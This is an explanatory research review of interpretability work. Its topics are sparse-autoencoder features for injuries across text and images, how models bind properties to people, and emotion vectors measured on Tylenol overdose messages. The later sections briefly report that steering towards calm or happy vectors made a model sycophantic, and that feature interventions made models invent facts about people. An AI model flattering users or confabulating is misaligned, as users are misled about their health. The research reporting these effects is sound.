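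Basu and colleagues also increased the activation of the 20 SAE features most closely associated with hazards. This corrected none of the 79 hazards that the model had missed and changed none of its 65 correct warnings. The result conflicts with the preeclampsia intervention less than it seems to, because their SAE was poor. They trained it on only 62,662 tokens, and an average of 1,455 of its features were active on each token, compared with about a hundred for the transcoders. A different steering method, which used the average difference between detected and missed hazards, corrected 19 of the 79 but lost 4 of the 65 correct warnings. The model's activations therefore did contain something that could improve its answers.

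## Whether the same features respond to pictures

People can show a model a photograph of a swollen wrist instead of describing it. An injury feature might fire on the photograph too if it represents the injury rather than the words for it. Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature was learned from text but also fired on images of the bridge. Templeton and colleagues found another feature, for backdoors in computer code (secret ways into a program), that fired on images of hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders and jewellery containing a USB drive. A hidden camera looks nothing like code, so the feature seems to respond to the idea of secret access.

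These examples show that a feature learned from text can respond to images, but not how reliably, because the images are illustrations rather than a random sample. Claude 3 Opus scored specificity only on text, so its scores don't show how often the bridge feature fires on photographs of other bridges or fails to fire on photographs of the right one.

When the researchers used images to search for features, they also found some that fired strongly on many different pictures, regardless of what the pictures showed. To filter these out of the results for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, they excluded every feature that was also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. The bridge feature then came first, followed by two features for San Francisco and one for landmarks and nature trails. Without a control image, a feature that fires on a photograph of a wound may be responding to photographs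 in general rather than to the wound.

None of the features that Templeton and colleagues discuss with images is for a body part, an injury or a disease. The closest is "brain sciences", an academic field. A feature for insecure code fired on images of people getting past security measures, but it concerns their actions rather than their bodies. Anthropic briefly mentions immunology as a subject whose features respond to images, but this is much weaker evidence than a set of medical images with the feature's activation on each would be.

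### Why one concept can have two features

Much of the later research uses CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. It turns each image and each caption into a single list of numbers, called an embedding. Training moves each image's embedding closer to its caption's, but image embeddings and caption embeddings still end up in different regions, a separation researchers call the modality gap.

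Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, tested whether a single concept has the same direction in both regions. For CLIP and three similar models, they trained one SAE on image embeddings and another on caption embeddings. They then looked for pairs of features that tended to be active on the same image and caption, and measured how far apart their directions were:

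distance = 1 − cos(u, v)

Here u is the direction of the image feature and v is the direction of the text feature, so identical directions have a distance of 0. The distance was 0.42 for a pair of baseball features and 0.50 for a pair of policeman features, although the images that activated each pair had a clear common subject. In all four models, even the pairs whose activations matched most closely usually had different directions.

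This gives an SAE trained on images and text together a reason to learn two features for one concept. If it uses a single feature for both, the best direction is halfway between u and v. When u and v have length 1 and a cosine of ρ, the squared error for each of them is:

(1 − ρ) / 2

For baseball, ρ is 0.58, so a shared feature would lose 21% of the squared length of each direction, while two separate features would lose none. Lee and colleagues prove that training for accurate reconstruction favours two features if the dictionary has enough room and concepts are sparse. A dictionary with too little room tends to merge directions that are close together, which may belong to different concepts.

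A model could likewise have one feature for descriptions of an injury and another for photographs of it. The catalog page for the text feature wouldn't indicate that the other feature exists. As with absorption, if the text feature were inactive on a picture of a broken arm, that wouldn't show that the model had failed to detect the injury.

### Training features to respond to both

Changing how an SAE is trained can make it use the same features for images and text. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, trained on matching pairs of images and captions and added this penalty:

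penalty = Σᵢ √(zᵢ² + wᵢ²)

zᵢ is the strength of feature i on the image, and wᵢ is its strength on the caption. If both activate the same feature at a strength of 1, the penalty is √2, or about 1.41. If they activate different features at that strength, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2, so training favours the shared feature. At each training step, the researchers also blocked a random set of features for both the image and its caption, so that both had to use the remaining ones.

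They tested the result by classifying photographs according to which category name had the most similar SAE features. With ten categories, accuracy rose from 65.7% for a standard SAE to 84.2%, compared with 91.6% for CLIP's full embeddings. With ImageNet's 1,000 categories, it rose only from 30.3% to 37.3%, compared with 68.6% for CLIP. Shared features worked much better for broad categories than for fine ones. Telling a burn from a rash may be more like the 1,000-category task.

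Kaushik and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise blonde hair in photographs of faces and used SAE features to explain its decisions. They named each feature after the word or phrase whose CLIP embedding was most similar to the feature's direction. The leading names included "blonde woman" and "young blonde" with the new training method, but "cactus", "heron" and "polar bear" with a standard SAE. A feature that responds only to images may point away from all text embeddings, so the nearest word can be a poor name for it. A feature that responds to pictures of wounds could be mislabelled in the same way.

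Lee and colleagues argue that forcing images and text to share features makes the reconstruction worse. Their alternative is to train a separate SAE for each and match the features afterwards, according to how often they are active on the same pairs. They compared the methods by using SAE features to find the right caption for a photograph, and the right photograph for a caption:

| Method | Reconstruction error | Right caption ranked first | Right photograph ranked first |
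|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE for both | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% |
| One SAE with the sharing penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| Separate SAEs, not matched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% |

Matching gave the best results here, though the sharing penalty classified ImageNet photographs slightly more accurately (26.6% against 25.1%). But a matched pair is still two features, while Templeton and colleagues reported single features that respond to both text and images. Matching could also pair features for different things that often appear together. If most photographs of plaster casts have captions about broken bones, it might match a visual feature for casts with a text feature for fractures.

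### Chat models that accept images

Chat models such as LLaVA and Qwen-VL cut an image into small patches and process them alongside the tokens of the user's question. Researchers can therefore train one SAE on activations from both patches and tokens and check whether a feature has the same meaning in each.

Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, compared the images and text that features respond to at five layers of LLaVA-NeXT 7B. Human raters described each feature's image examples and text examples separately, then judged whether the descriptions matched. The proportion of matches increased in deeper layers. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, also saw images and text about the same concept activate overlapping features in LLaVA 1.5, but call the finding preliminary and did not measure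 the overlap.

The shared features in deep layers may have little effect on how the model describes an image. When Rajaram and colleagues set the activations at every image patch to zero after layer 12, the model's descriptions remained coherent. This suggests that the model had already copied the relevant information from the patches to the text tokens. A feature in layer 24 could therefore detect a wound in a picture accurately and still contribute almost nothing to the answer.

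Steering gave more direct evidence that images and text use different directions. The researchers averaged the activations for images in each of two ImageNet categories, then added the difference between the averages to the patches of a new image. When they steered a picture of hay bales towards "pizza", the model described a picnic. Directions computed from the category names did no better than random ones. A text direction for "injury" might therefore have no effect on a photograph, even in a model that can recognise injuries. The result doesn't contradict the Golden Gate Bridge example, because the directions tested here were not SAE features.

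Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B and used language models to describe far more features. They compared a standard SAE with one trained to take account of an image's layout. Their method groups patches that are close together and linked by the model's attention. It then penalises features that are active in several groups and encourages the patches within a group to use the same few features. This is meant to stop a feature for a park bench, for example, from also firing on the grass around it.

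In the table, "both" is the share of described features that respond to images and text, and "same meaning" is the share of those features whose two descriptions are consistent. Multiplying the two shares gives the share of all described features with a consistent meaning.

| Layer | Standard: both | Same meaning | Share of all | Grouped: both | Same meaning | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
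| 5 | 77% | 29% | 23% | 72% | 34% | 24% |
| 10 | 77% | 33% | 25% | 48% | 37% | 18% |
| 15 | 68% | 32% | 22% | 40% | 35% | 14% |
| 20 | 66% | 31% | 20% | 55% | 32% | 18% |

Most features in the standard SAE respond to both images and text, but only about a third of those have a similar meaning in each. Grouping the patches raises that proportion at every layer. But it also leaves fewer features that respond to both, so the share of all features that have a similar meaning in images and text falls at three of the four layers.

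Some features respond to unrelated things in pictures and text. One fires on pictures of pugs and on the word "umpire", and another fires on city skylines and on text about Pomeranian dogs. A catalog that showed only text examples would not reveal that the first feature responds to pugs. The clearest body-part example among the case studies is a feature for a dog with its tongue out, which fires on the tongue in pictures and on mentions of it in captions. Liao and colleagues also list "torso", "head" and "foot" among the common themes in descriptions of the image examples. Those lists don't show whether the same features fire on the words, or whether the bodies are human.

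Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, found far fewer shared features in LLaVA-NeXT-8B. Among the first 5,000 features of one SAE, they classified 2,291 as textual, 470 as visual and 132 as both, including ones for kayaking and breakfast food. To count as both, a feature's image and text descriptions had to have a similarity of at least 0.8 according to CLIP and a similar model. The number of shared features fell to 23 at a threshold of 0.9 and rose to 223 at 0.7.

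The gap between about 5% of classified features here and 20–25% in Qwen's standard SAE could reflect the different models, but the definitions also differ a lot. Even the count of 132 may be too high, because the model that described the images also saw the accompanying questions and answers, and the model that described the text also saw the images. The two descriptions could therefore be more alike than the inputs that activate the feature. Lanza and colleagues also tried steering with one feature of each type, but say that their results don't establish causation.

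### Anatomy learned from scans

Medical image models have clearer features for anatomy, but these come from images alone. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained SAEs on BiomedParse, which specialises in biomedical images, and on the general-purpose image model DINOv3. They used 909,873 two-dimensional images from 1,844 CT and MRI scans. The best SAE for BiomedParse reproduced 94.1% of the variance in the model's embeddings (R² = 0.941).

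A high R² doesn't show that the features mean anything. R² still reached 0.915 for a version of BiomedParse with random weights, which had learned nothing about anatomy. A better test is whether the features can identify which anatomy is visible in an image. BiomedParse's full embeddings had an average AUC of 0.907 on this task, and ten SAE features recovered 87.8% of that performance. If that percentage is a simple ratio of AUCs, the ten features had an AUC of about 0.80. Guessing would score 0.5, so they would have kept about 73% of the full embeddings' improvement over guessing. SAEs on the random model reached AUCs of only 0.61–0.65.

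These features had no verbal descriptions, so Wesp and colleagues had a medical vision-language model describe 100 features from each model, using the images that activated them most and information about the scans. A separate run of the vision-language model then had to pick the right description for each feature from five options. It picked correctly for 70 of the BiomedParse features and 83 of the DINOv3 features, compared with about 20 of each expected from guessing.

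An SAE can learn a kidney feature from scans because kidneys have a recognisable appearance, even if the image model has never processed the word "kidney". A written label connects the feature to language only afterwards. Wesp and colleagues built a text search for scans in which a language model matches the query to these labels. When they requested abdominal CT images of an elderly patient, the search returned abdominal images using DINOv3 features but chest images using BiomedParse features. The query text did not activate an image feature in either case. But if a feature learned from text fires on a scan, the model itself must have connected the text with the image.

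The dataset also excludes scans showing disease, so the study can't show whether a feature for a thigh bone would respond differently to a broken one and a healthy one. Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, studied patients with disease, using abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results. They trained a separate SAE for each type of data, which gave 343 image features, 3,315 report features and 627 laboratory features. The image features included one for ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, and one for an enlarged spleen. A report feature for liver cirrhosis was associated with a later diagnosis of liver cancer at all the sites they tested.

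Holland and colleagues linked features across the three types of data by how strongly they were correlated. Each type had its own underlying model, so no feature could respond to both a scan and a report. Correlation can also link features for different conditions that occur in the same patients. For example, features for fluid in the body were closely correlated with laboratory features for low albumin, a blood protein, because both often accompany cirrhosis.

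Nearly half of the image features associated with later disease had no consistent counterpart in the radiologists' reports. Some visual signs of illness may therefore be rare in medical writing, and a dictionary trained only on text would be unlikely to learn features for them.

### A test for injury

To find out whether an injury feature responds to pictures, researchers could first choose the feature using text alone and then test it on new captions and photographs. Each injury would need a control that looks similar:

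| | Injured | Uninjured control |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | "a boy with a deep cut on his forearm" | "a boy with red paint on his forearm" |
| Photograph | a forearm with a deep cut | the same forearm with red paint |

The control photographs should include healthy people in hospital beds, since a feature could respond to the setting. Researchers should also remove any writing from the images, because a feature could respond to the words on a "First aid" sign. For X-rays, the controls should show healthy bones from the same angle as the broken ones.

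The most important comparison is between photographs of injured and uninjured people. A feature might fire more weakly on all images than on text because of the modality gap, but still separate these two groups. Suppose it fires on 80 of 100 photographs of injured people. If it also fires on 78 of 100 photographs of uninjured people, it is responding to something common to both, such as skin. If it fires on only five photographs of uninjured people, it is probably responding to the injury or to a visible sign of it, such as swelling.

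If the feature fires on the captions but not the photographs, the next step would be to look for a separate image feature that fires on the matching photographs, as Lee and colleagues did. Finding one would show that the model represents injuries in both text and images but that the SAE uses a separate feature for each.

Steering would test whether the model uses the feature when it processes a picture. Lee and colleagues ran a similar test on 80 kinds of object. For each kind, they found the text feature most associated with the object and added the direction of the matching image feature to the representations of 100 images without the object. They then checked whether the nearest other images contained the object. Researchers can see the effect of steering a chat model in its answer. When Rajaram and colleagues activated a water-related feature on every patch of a picture of a cannon on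 dry land, LLaVA-NeXT described a moat.

An injury feature should be tested both by raising it and by setting it to zero. Raising it on a photograph of a healthy arm should make the model describe an injury. Setting it to zero on a photograph of a cut arm should make the model describe the arm but not the cut, though this may be harder to achieve because features for blood or bandages could still reveal the injury. Changes of the same size in random directions should have neither effect.

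The larger Gemma 3 models accept images, so researchers could test whether the bruise feature from Gemma Scope 2, number 46260, also responds to pictures. At a similar depth, LLaVA-NeXT 7B still depended on the image patches.

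## Whether an injury is tied to a particular person

Some features in Claude 3 Sonnet each respond to a particular person. Templeton and colleagues list features for Margaret Thatcher, Abraham Lincoln, Amelia Earhart, Albert Einstein and Rosalind Franklin, which are active on descriptions of these people and on related historical context. A few of the texts that activate these features most strongly mention death or remains. One for the Thatcher feature begins "Margaret Thatcher died today", and one for the Earhart feature is about whether some bones are Earhart's.

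These examples reflect what people write about Thatcher and Earhart, and don't show that the features represent a death. Other texts that activate the Thatcher feature are about her arrival at Downing Street and her working-class voters. Death features may well be active on the news of her death too, but features for a person and a bodily state being active on the same text doesn't link the two. "Margaret Thatcher attended Ronald Reagan's funeral" should activate the Thatcher feature and features for death, although Thatcher was alive at the time.

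### Who hurt whom

An SAE rebuilds the activations at a token by adding up feature directions, and the sum is the same in any order. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for Anna, one for Ben and one for injury, and all three are active at the full stop of each sentence:

| Sentence | Active features at the full stop | Who is hurt |
|---|---|---|
| "Anna hurt Ben." | Anna, Ben, injury | Ben |
| "Ben hurt Anna." | Anna, Ben, injury | Anna |

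The two sets of features are identical, so they can't be used to tell who is hurt. Differences in feature strength wouldn't necessarily identify the injured person either. If the feature for the most recent name were always stronger, Ben's feature would be stronger in "Anna hurt Ben" and Anna's in "Ben was hurt by Anna", but Ben is the injured person in both. The model needs further information that connects the injury to Ben.

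A combined feature for "Ben is injured" would show whose injury it is, but a dictionary would need one for every pair of person and injury. For a thousand people and 50 injuries, that means 50,000 features, compared with 1,050 if each person and each injury has its own. SAE training does sometimes favour combinations. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a small dictionary with features for circle, square, red, blue and green, in which a blue square activates two features. A larger dictionary can have a feature for each combination of colour and shape, so that only one has to fire. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), this tends to happen when two things often occur together. A large dictionary might therefore combine Lincoln and assassination, which often occur together, unlike an ordinary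 Ben and a broken wrist.

A feature could also represent a word in a particular role. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) tests SAEs on pairs of a grammatical position and a word, such as "actor" as the subject of a sentence. SAEs learned these pairs well when training pushed their features towards them. So role-specific features are possible, but the researchers chose the pairs in advance, which nobody did for the public catalogs. Grammatical position also isn't enough to identify the injured person, since Ben is the object of "Anna hurt Ben" and the subject of "Ben was hurt by Anna".

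In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared four older models' activations for sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author" with those for a passive version ("the author was saved by the lawyer") and a reversed version ("the author saved the lawyer"). In all four models, the activations for the reversed version were closer to those for the original, even though it changes who saved whom. People who rated such sentences judged the passive version more similar to the original.

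In a second experiment, a simple classifier used the activations to predict whether two sentences agreed about who gave something to whom. Its accuracy was mostly below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Using the weights of one attention head in BERT, a small model from 2018, it reached 79%. A model may therefore compute the roles while its attention heads move information, without making the roles prominent in the activations that an SAE reads. The largest of the four models had about 8 billion parameters, so current models may do better.

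### Tags that connect a person to a property

Research on binding suggests that models use something like tags. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave Meta's LLaMA 30B short texts that place, for example, Alice in the French capital and Bob in the Thai one. They then asked which city each person lives in. Their hypothesis was that the model adds matching tags to a name and its country:

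activation at name k = f(name) + b(k)

activation at country k = g(country) + b′(k)

Here k is the number of the pair, and b(k) and b′(k) are its two tags. To answer a question about Bob, the model selects the country whose tag matches Bob's. If injuries work the same way, an injury feature would be part of the content, g, and the tag would show whose injury it is.

Feng and Steinhardt used 500 samples to estimate the difference between the tags of the first and second pairs, then used that difference to swap the tags. The table shows how often the model still gave the correct answer for the original text.

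| Tags swapped | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| Names only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping both sets restored the original answers because each name matched its own country again. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. Together, these results are strong evidence that the model uses the tags.

The tags partly transferred between tasks. With three people in the text, tags from a task about fruit gave 80% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for tags from the capitals task itself and 33% for guessing. Tags from a task with short biographies gave only 47%. It was the only task whose properties were several tokens long, as injuries often are ("a hairline fracture of the left wrist"), so injuries may be harder to tie to a person than countries are. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering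 task in which the model used a different mechanism.

Later studies looked at how a model finds the right entry. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) reports that information about the order of mention affects which property a model connects to which name. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that order isn't enough in longer lists. They gave nine open models texts such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and asked what Tim loves. They then replaced the activations at the last token with those from another prompt, in which Ann came second and loved pie, and the question was about Ann. The new answer depends on what the copied activations contain:

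| Information in the copied activations | New answer |
|---|---|
| The position in the list (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer (pie) | pie |

The models used a mixture of all three kinds of information. In lists of 20 entries, position largely determined the answer at the beginning and end. In the middle, it explained only about 20% of answers, and its signal spread to neighbouring entries. A formula combining all three predicted the answer probabilities of Gemma-2-2B-IT with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. Position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all the entries as equally likely. So if a model confused two people in a list of 20 casualties, they would probably be neighbours in the middle of the list.

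A patient can have an injury, an allergy and a prescription, so a tag for the person alone may not be enough to tell these apart. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts in which each person or object has several properties. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, the activations at the properties formed a rough grid, with one direction for whose property it was and another for what kind of property it was. Moving an activation along the grid shifted the model towards the expected new answer, while random changes had little or no effect.

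Models can also keep only a limited number of pairs apart. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, increased the number of pairs until recall fell halfway from its one-pair level to chance. The median number of pairs at that point was 3 for open models trained with older methods and 16 for those trained with newer ones. The largest model tested had 12 billion parameters, so these figures probably underestimate what the leading models can do.

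None of these binding experiments used SAE features. Where the researchers intervened, they changed whole activations or directions found by other methods, such as averaging and regression. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) has the closest SAE result. It classifies features that are active on a large share of tokens and associates one class with "context binding". A feature that is active so often can't mean "Ben is injured", but it could help connect Ben to an injury that a rarer feature represents. The rarer feature's catalog page wouldn't show that connection.

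Researchers could test this by swapping tags while measuring how active an injury feature is. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a suitable design, which computes the tags from half of the names and swaps them on questions about the other half. If the swap made the model answer that Anna, rather than Ben, had the broken wrist, but left the injury feature just as active, then the feature would represent that someone is hurt and the tag would represent who.

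### One speaker and one feeling

Features can combine to produce a conclusion about someone in a text. In a prompt from Templeton and colleagues, a solitude feature (1M/22623) and a sadness feature (1M/781220) both contributed to how Claude 3 Sonnet completed "John feels". The solitude feature is active from the word "alone" onwards. The sadness feature is active on "John feels", although the prompt never mentions sadness.

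The sadness feature isn't specific to John. Its examples include a sad child and a woman who has just lost her husband. It is connected to John here because it becomes active just after a second mention of his name. John is the only person in the prompt, as the pregnant patient is in the preeclampsia case, so the model couldn't confuse him with anyone else.

Adding a second speaker to the prompt would test binding, which here means whether the model connects a feeling to the right person. After John's sentence, Mary could say, "I'm so glad everyone came", and the prompt could end with either "John feels" or "Mary feels". If the sadness feature were active only when the prompt ended with "John feels", the model would have connected the sadness to John. Equal activity with both endings would mean that the feature reflected the mood of the passage. For an injury, the prompt could be "Ben broke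 his wrist and Anna drove him to hospital", followed by either "Ben's wrist is" or "Anna's wrist is".

### People the model has never read about

Most injured people aren't famous enough to have a feature of their own. Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary with N live features has about an even chance of including a concept that appears once in N tokens. For their largest dictionary, N is about 12 million. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need roughly a billion live features for the same chance. They measured this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, but there is no obvious reason for people to be different.

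A model can represent something that has no feature of its own by combining features for its attributes. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together specify New York City. Features for a first name, a job and a home town might specify a private individual in the same way. This works only if the model also represents that these attributes belong to the same person, so the binding problem remains.

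Models also have features that separate names they can recall facts about from names they can't. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched for these features in the Gemma Scope dictionaries in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They counted a name as known if Gemma got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. In Gemma 2 2B, a known-name feature is active on LeBron James and an unknown-name feature is active on Wilson Brown, an invented player. The two features also separate known from unknown films, cities and songs. When the researchers increased the unknown-name feature, the chat version refused to answer almost all of 100 test questions. Increasing the known-name feature made it invent an answer about Brown.

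Lindsey and colleagues found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku when they asked it which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays. Features for being unable to answer seem to be active by default in conversations with a user, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress both groups. Activating the known-answer features on the Batkin question made Haiku name a seemingly random sport. But activating the unfamiliar-name features didn't make it refuse the Jordan question, and the interventions had to be strong to work. These features are therefore probably only part of the mechanism.

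An unfamiliar-name feature indicates that the model lacks information about a person, but it doesn't identify that person. It could be equally active for two strangers, and then it wouldn't help the model distinguish which of them broke a wrist. But the model can use a fact in the prompt about someone who wasn't in its training data. The binding experiments worked with ordinary first names, such as Alice and Bob, and made-up facts. A user who describes their own injury may not give a name.

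Recognising a name can also cause mistakes. Haiku wrongly credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper, apparently because recognising his name weakened the features that represent being unable to answer. A model could similarly invent an illness for a celebrity but respond that it has no information about a stranger's health.

A model might make a different error with strangers. Ferrando and colleagues found that the unknown-name feature makes certain attention heads attend less to the name, which disrupts recall of facts learned in training. If it also disrupts recall of facts from the prompt, a model might recall a stranger's injury less reliably than a celebrity's. Prompts that give the same injury to a famous person and an invented one would test this.

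### A record that changes over time

The prompt about John shows that features can combine to answer a question about a person. A lasting record of someone's body would also have to persist when the text changed subject and update when a wound healed. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of record for boxes rather than bodies. They listed the contents of seven boxes, described objects being added, removed or moved, and then asked what was in one box.

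If CodeLlama 13B kept a running record of where objects were, its activations at the last token should contain every object's location. Probes trained to read those locations were right for less than 30% of the objects mentioned, compared with about 12% for guessing. Probes that only had to detect whether an object was in the box in question were right almost 90% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The updated contents of a box also couldn't be read from the words that described each change. The model seems to gather the relevant facts when asked instead of updating a record as it reads.

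A model could likewise retrieve Ben's injury whenever someone asks about Ben, even if no feature stays active to represent his current condition. Nobody has shown that an SAE feature in the published catalogs tracks one person's condition. The boxes are only an analogy, though, and a model that writes out its reasoning could record each person's condition in its own text.

Recovery may be harder to represent than injury. Tang and colleagues found that when an object was removed from a box, the models suppressed the object's name in general, not just for that box. If a model treated healing the same way, "Ben's fracture has healed" could make the model less likely to mention a fracture that Anna still has. A simple test would be to describe both fractures, report that Ben's has healed and ask about Anna's.

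## A user who reports an overdose

The most carefully controlled published experiment on messages in which users describe their own health comes from Anthropic. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) varied the dose of Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, that a user reported taking, and measured how the activation of emotion vectors changed inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. These vectors aren't SAE features, so the result isn't directly comparable with the catalogs.

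### Building an emotion vector

The researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, or 1,200 stories. The instructions banned the word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion in other ways, including actions, dialogue and physical sensations. The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for emotion e is:

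vₑ = mₑ − m̄

Here mₑ is the average for that emotion's stories and m̄ is the average across all 171 emotions. To use invented numbers, if the "afraid" stories average (5, 2) and all emotions together average (4, 0), the "afraid" vector is (1, 2). The subtraction removes what the stories have in common, such as being short fiction. The researchers also took the main directions in which activations vary across unemotional conversations and removed enough of them to account for half of that variation.

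An SAE learns its features without labels, and each feature is inactive on most tokens. The emotion vectors come from a list of emotion words that the researchers chose in advance, and each vector has a positive or negative value on every token. The method produces a vector for every word on the list, even if the model doesn't represent that emotion as a separate concept. One team member explored emotion-related SAE features early in the project, but the published dose tests use the vectors.

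A vector's name can mislead in the same way as a feature's label. When Sofroniew and colleagues grouped similar vectors, "hurt" was in the same group as "heartbroken", "humiliated" and "lonely", so it probably represents hurt feelings rather than wounds. The vectors closest to a bodily state are ones like "tired", "sleepy" and "worn out". The researchers expect the same method would work for hunger or soreness, but they studied only emotions. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a direction for pain in the open model Llama-3.1-8B. Its cosine similarity is 0.24 with joy, 0.16 with anger and 0.00 with calm, so at least in that model, a fall in "calm" wouldn't imply a rise in pain.

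Two other groups have built emotion vectors for open models. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) used 205,200 new stories and Gemma 2 27B, before any training as a chatbot. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used two smaller chat models. In all three models, the main difference between emotions was how pleasant they are, and its peak correlations with human ratings were 0.72 to 0.83, compared with 0.81 in Sonnet 4.5. Arousal, or how intense an emotion is, was less stable, and van der Ben and colleagues found that it depended heavily on which model had written the stories. "Afraid" and "calm" differ in both pleasantness and arousal, so the contrast between them may depend partly on the stories.

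Hollowell also found that at least 52% of the vectors were most active on a token that carries no concept. Even in documents that contained the emotion word, the vectors peaked on that word only 6.1% of the time. A vector can therefore track the emotion of a passage while the token where it peaks is little help in explaining why.

### Changing only the dose

The main test used the message "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". X ranged from a safe dose to a dangerous one, 500 to 16,000 mg according to The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*. Sofroniew and colleagues measured the vectors at the last token before the reply. As the dose became life-threatening, "afraid" grew stronger and "calm" weakened, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026).

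The test separates meaning from wording better than most evidence about SAE features. Every version mentions the same drug and back pain, and none contains a word like "overdose" or "poison". To respond differently to the larger dose, the model has to combine the number with the drug. Sofroniew and colleagues also varied the numbers in other messages, and concluded that the vectors follow meaning rather than specific words or numbers.

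The rise in "afraid" is firmer evidence than the fall in "calm". Vectors for pleasant and unpleasant emotions tend to point in opposite directions in this model, so the two changes may partly be the same change measured twice. A second set of vectors, built from dialogues instead of stories, mostly agreed with the first on messages with implied emotions, but agreement was much lower for "calm" and "loving".

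In another test, the user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, says the pain is gone and asks for help getting more. The dose is either 1,000 mg or 8,000 mg, so the two messages differ by one digit. At that digit, there is no clear difference in the "terrified" vector's activity in the early layers. In later layers, the vector becomes more active for the larger dose, and the gap is widest just before the reply. This pattern is consistent with the model first processing the number and only later working out what it means for someone taking Tylenol.

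### The user's body, the danger or the reply

The vectors could be responding to the state of the user's body, the danger of the situation or the emotion that suits the reply. They probably don't just reflect the feeling the user expresses, because the message is cheerful and "terrified" is still higher at the larger dose, even on the user's own words. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret this as the model's assessment of the situation.

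The emotion of the reply probably explains much of the activity in the main test. The researchers wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion should differ from the assistant's. In one, a user has had sharp chest pains for weeks but is sure they are nothing to worry about. Across the eight messages, the vectors' values at the end of the message correlated only weakly with their values just before the reply (0.11). The values just before the reply correlated more strongly with those during the reply (0.87) than the values at the end of the message did (0.59). The main Tylenol test also measured the vectors just before the reply, so Anthropic describes them as tracking Claude's reaction.

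The danger itself also seems to matter, because "terrified" already differs between the two doses before the user's cheerful message ends. When another user asks whether it is safe to mix cocaine and alcohol, the "afraid" vector is active where the reply lists risks such as a heart attack or stroke, although the user hasn't reported taking either drug. It is also active when a user reports that someone is breaking into their apartment, which is a threat but not an injury.

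There is much less evidence that the vectors represent the user's body. The model must have some information about the effect of the dose, because the vectors change with the dose. But that information could be in other features, such as ones for toxic substances or liver damage, which then influence "afraid". An overdose and a burglar can both activate "afraid", so the vector doesn't show what is wrong with the user, or whether anything is physically wrong.

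Both Tylenol messages are in the first person, so neither changes who took the drug. A fuller test could compare these four messages:

| Message | User in danger now | Anyone in danger now |
|---|---|---|
| "I just took 8,000 mg of Tylenol." | yes | yes |
| "My sister just took 8,000 mg of Tylenol." | no | yes |
| "I took 8,000 mg of Tylenol ten years ago." | no | no |
| "The hero of my novel takes 8,000 mg of Tylenol." | no | only in the story |

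If the vector were much more active on the first message than on the second, that would suggest that its activity depends on whether the user is the one at risk. Equal activity on those two and less on the others would suggest that it responds to current danger to anyone. If activity were the same on all four, the vector would be responding to the drug and the dose regardless of the situation.

The sister's overdose would still call for an alarmed reply, so comparing these messages can't fully separate the effect of the danger from the effect of the reply. Researchers could instead ask the model to translate each message into French without answering it. The model wouldn't need to express alarm of its own in a translation, so any remaining difference between the first and third messages would be more likely to come from the danger.

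The dose tests also don't show whether "afraid" causes the model to warn the user. Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering Sonnet 4.5 towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell users what they want to hear, while steering away from them made it harsher. Raising "calm" might therefore weaken the warning to a cheerful user who wants more Tylenol. Researchers could test the link directly by lowering "afraid" at 8,000 mg and checking whether the model still warns the user.

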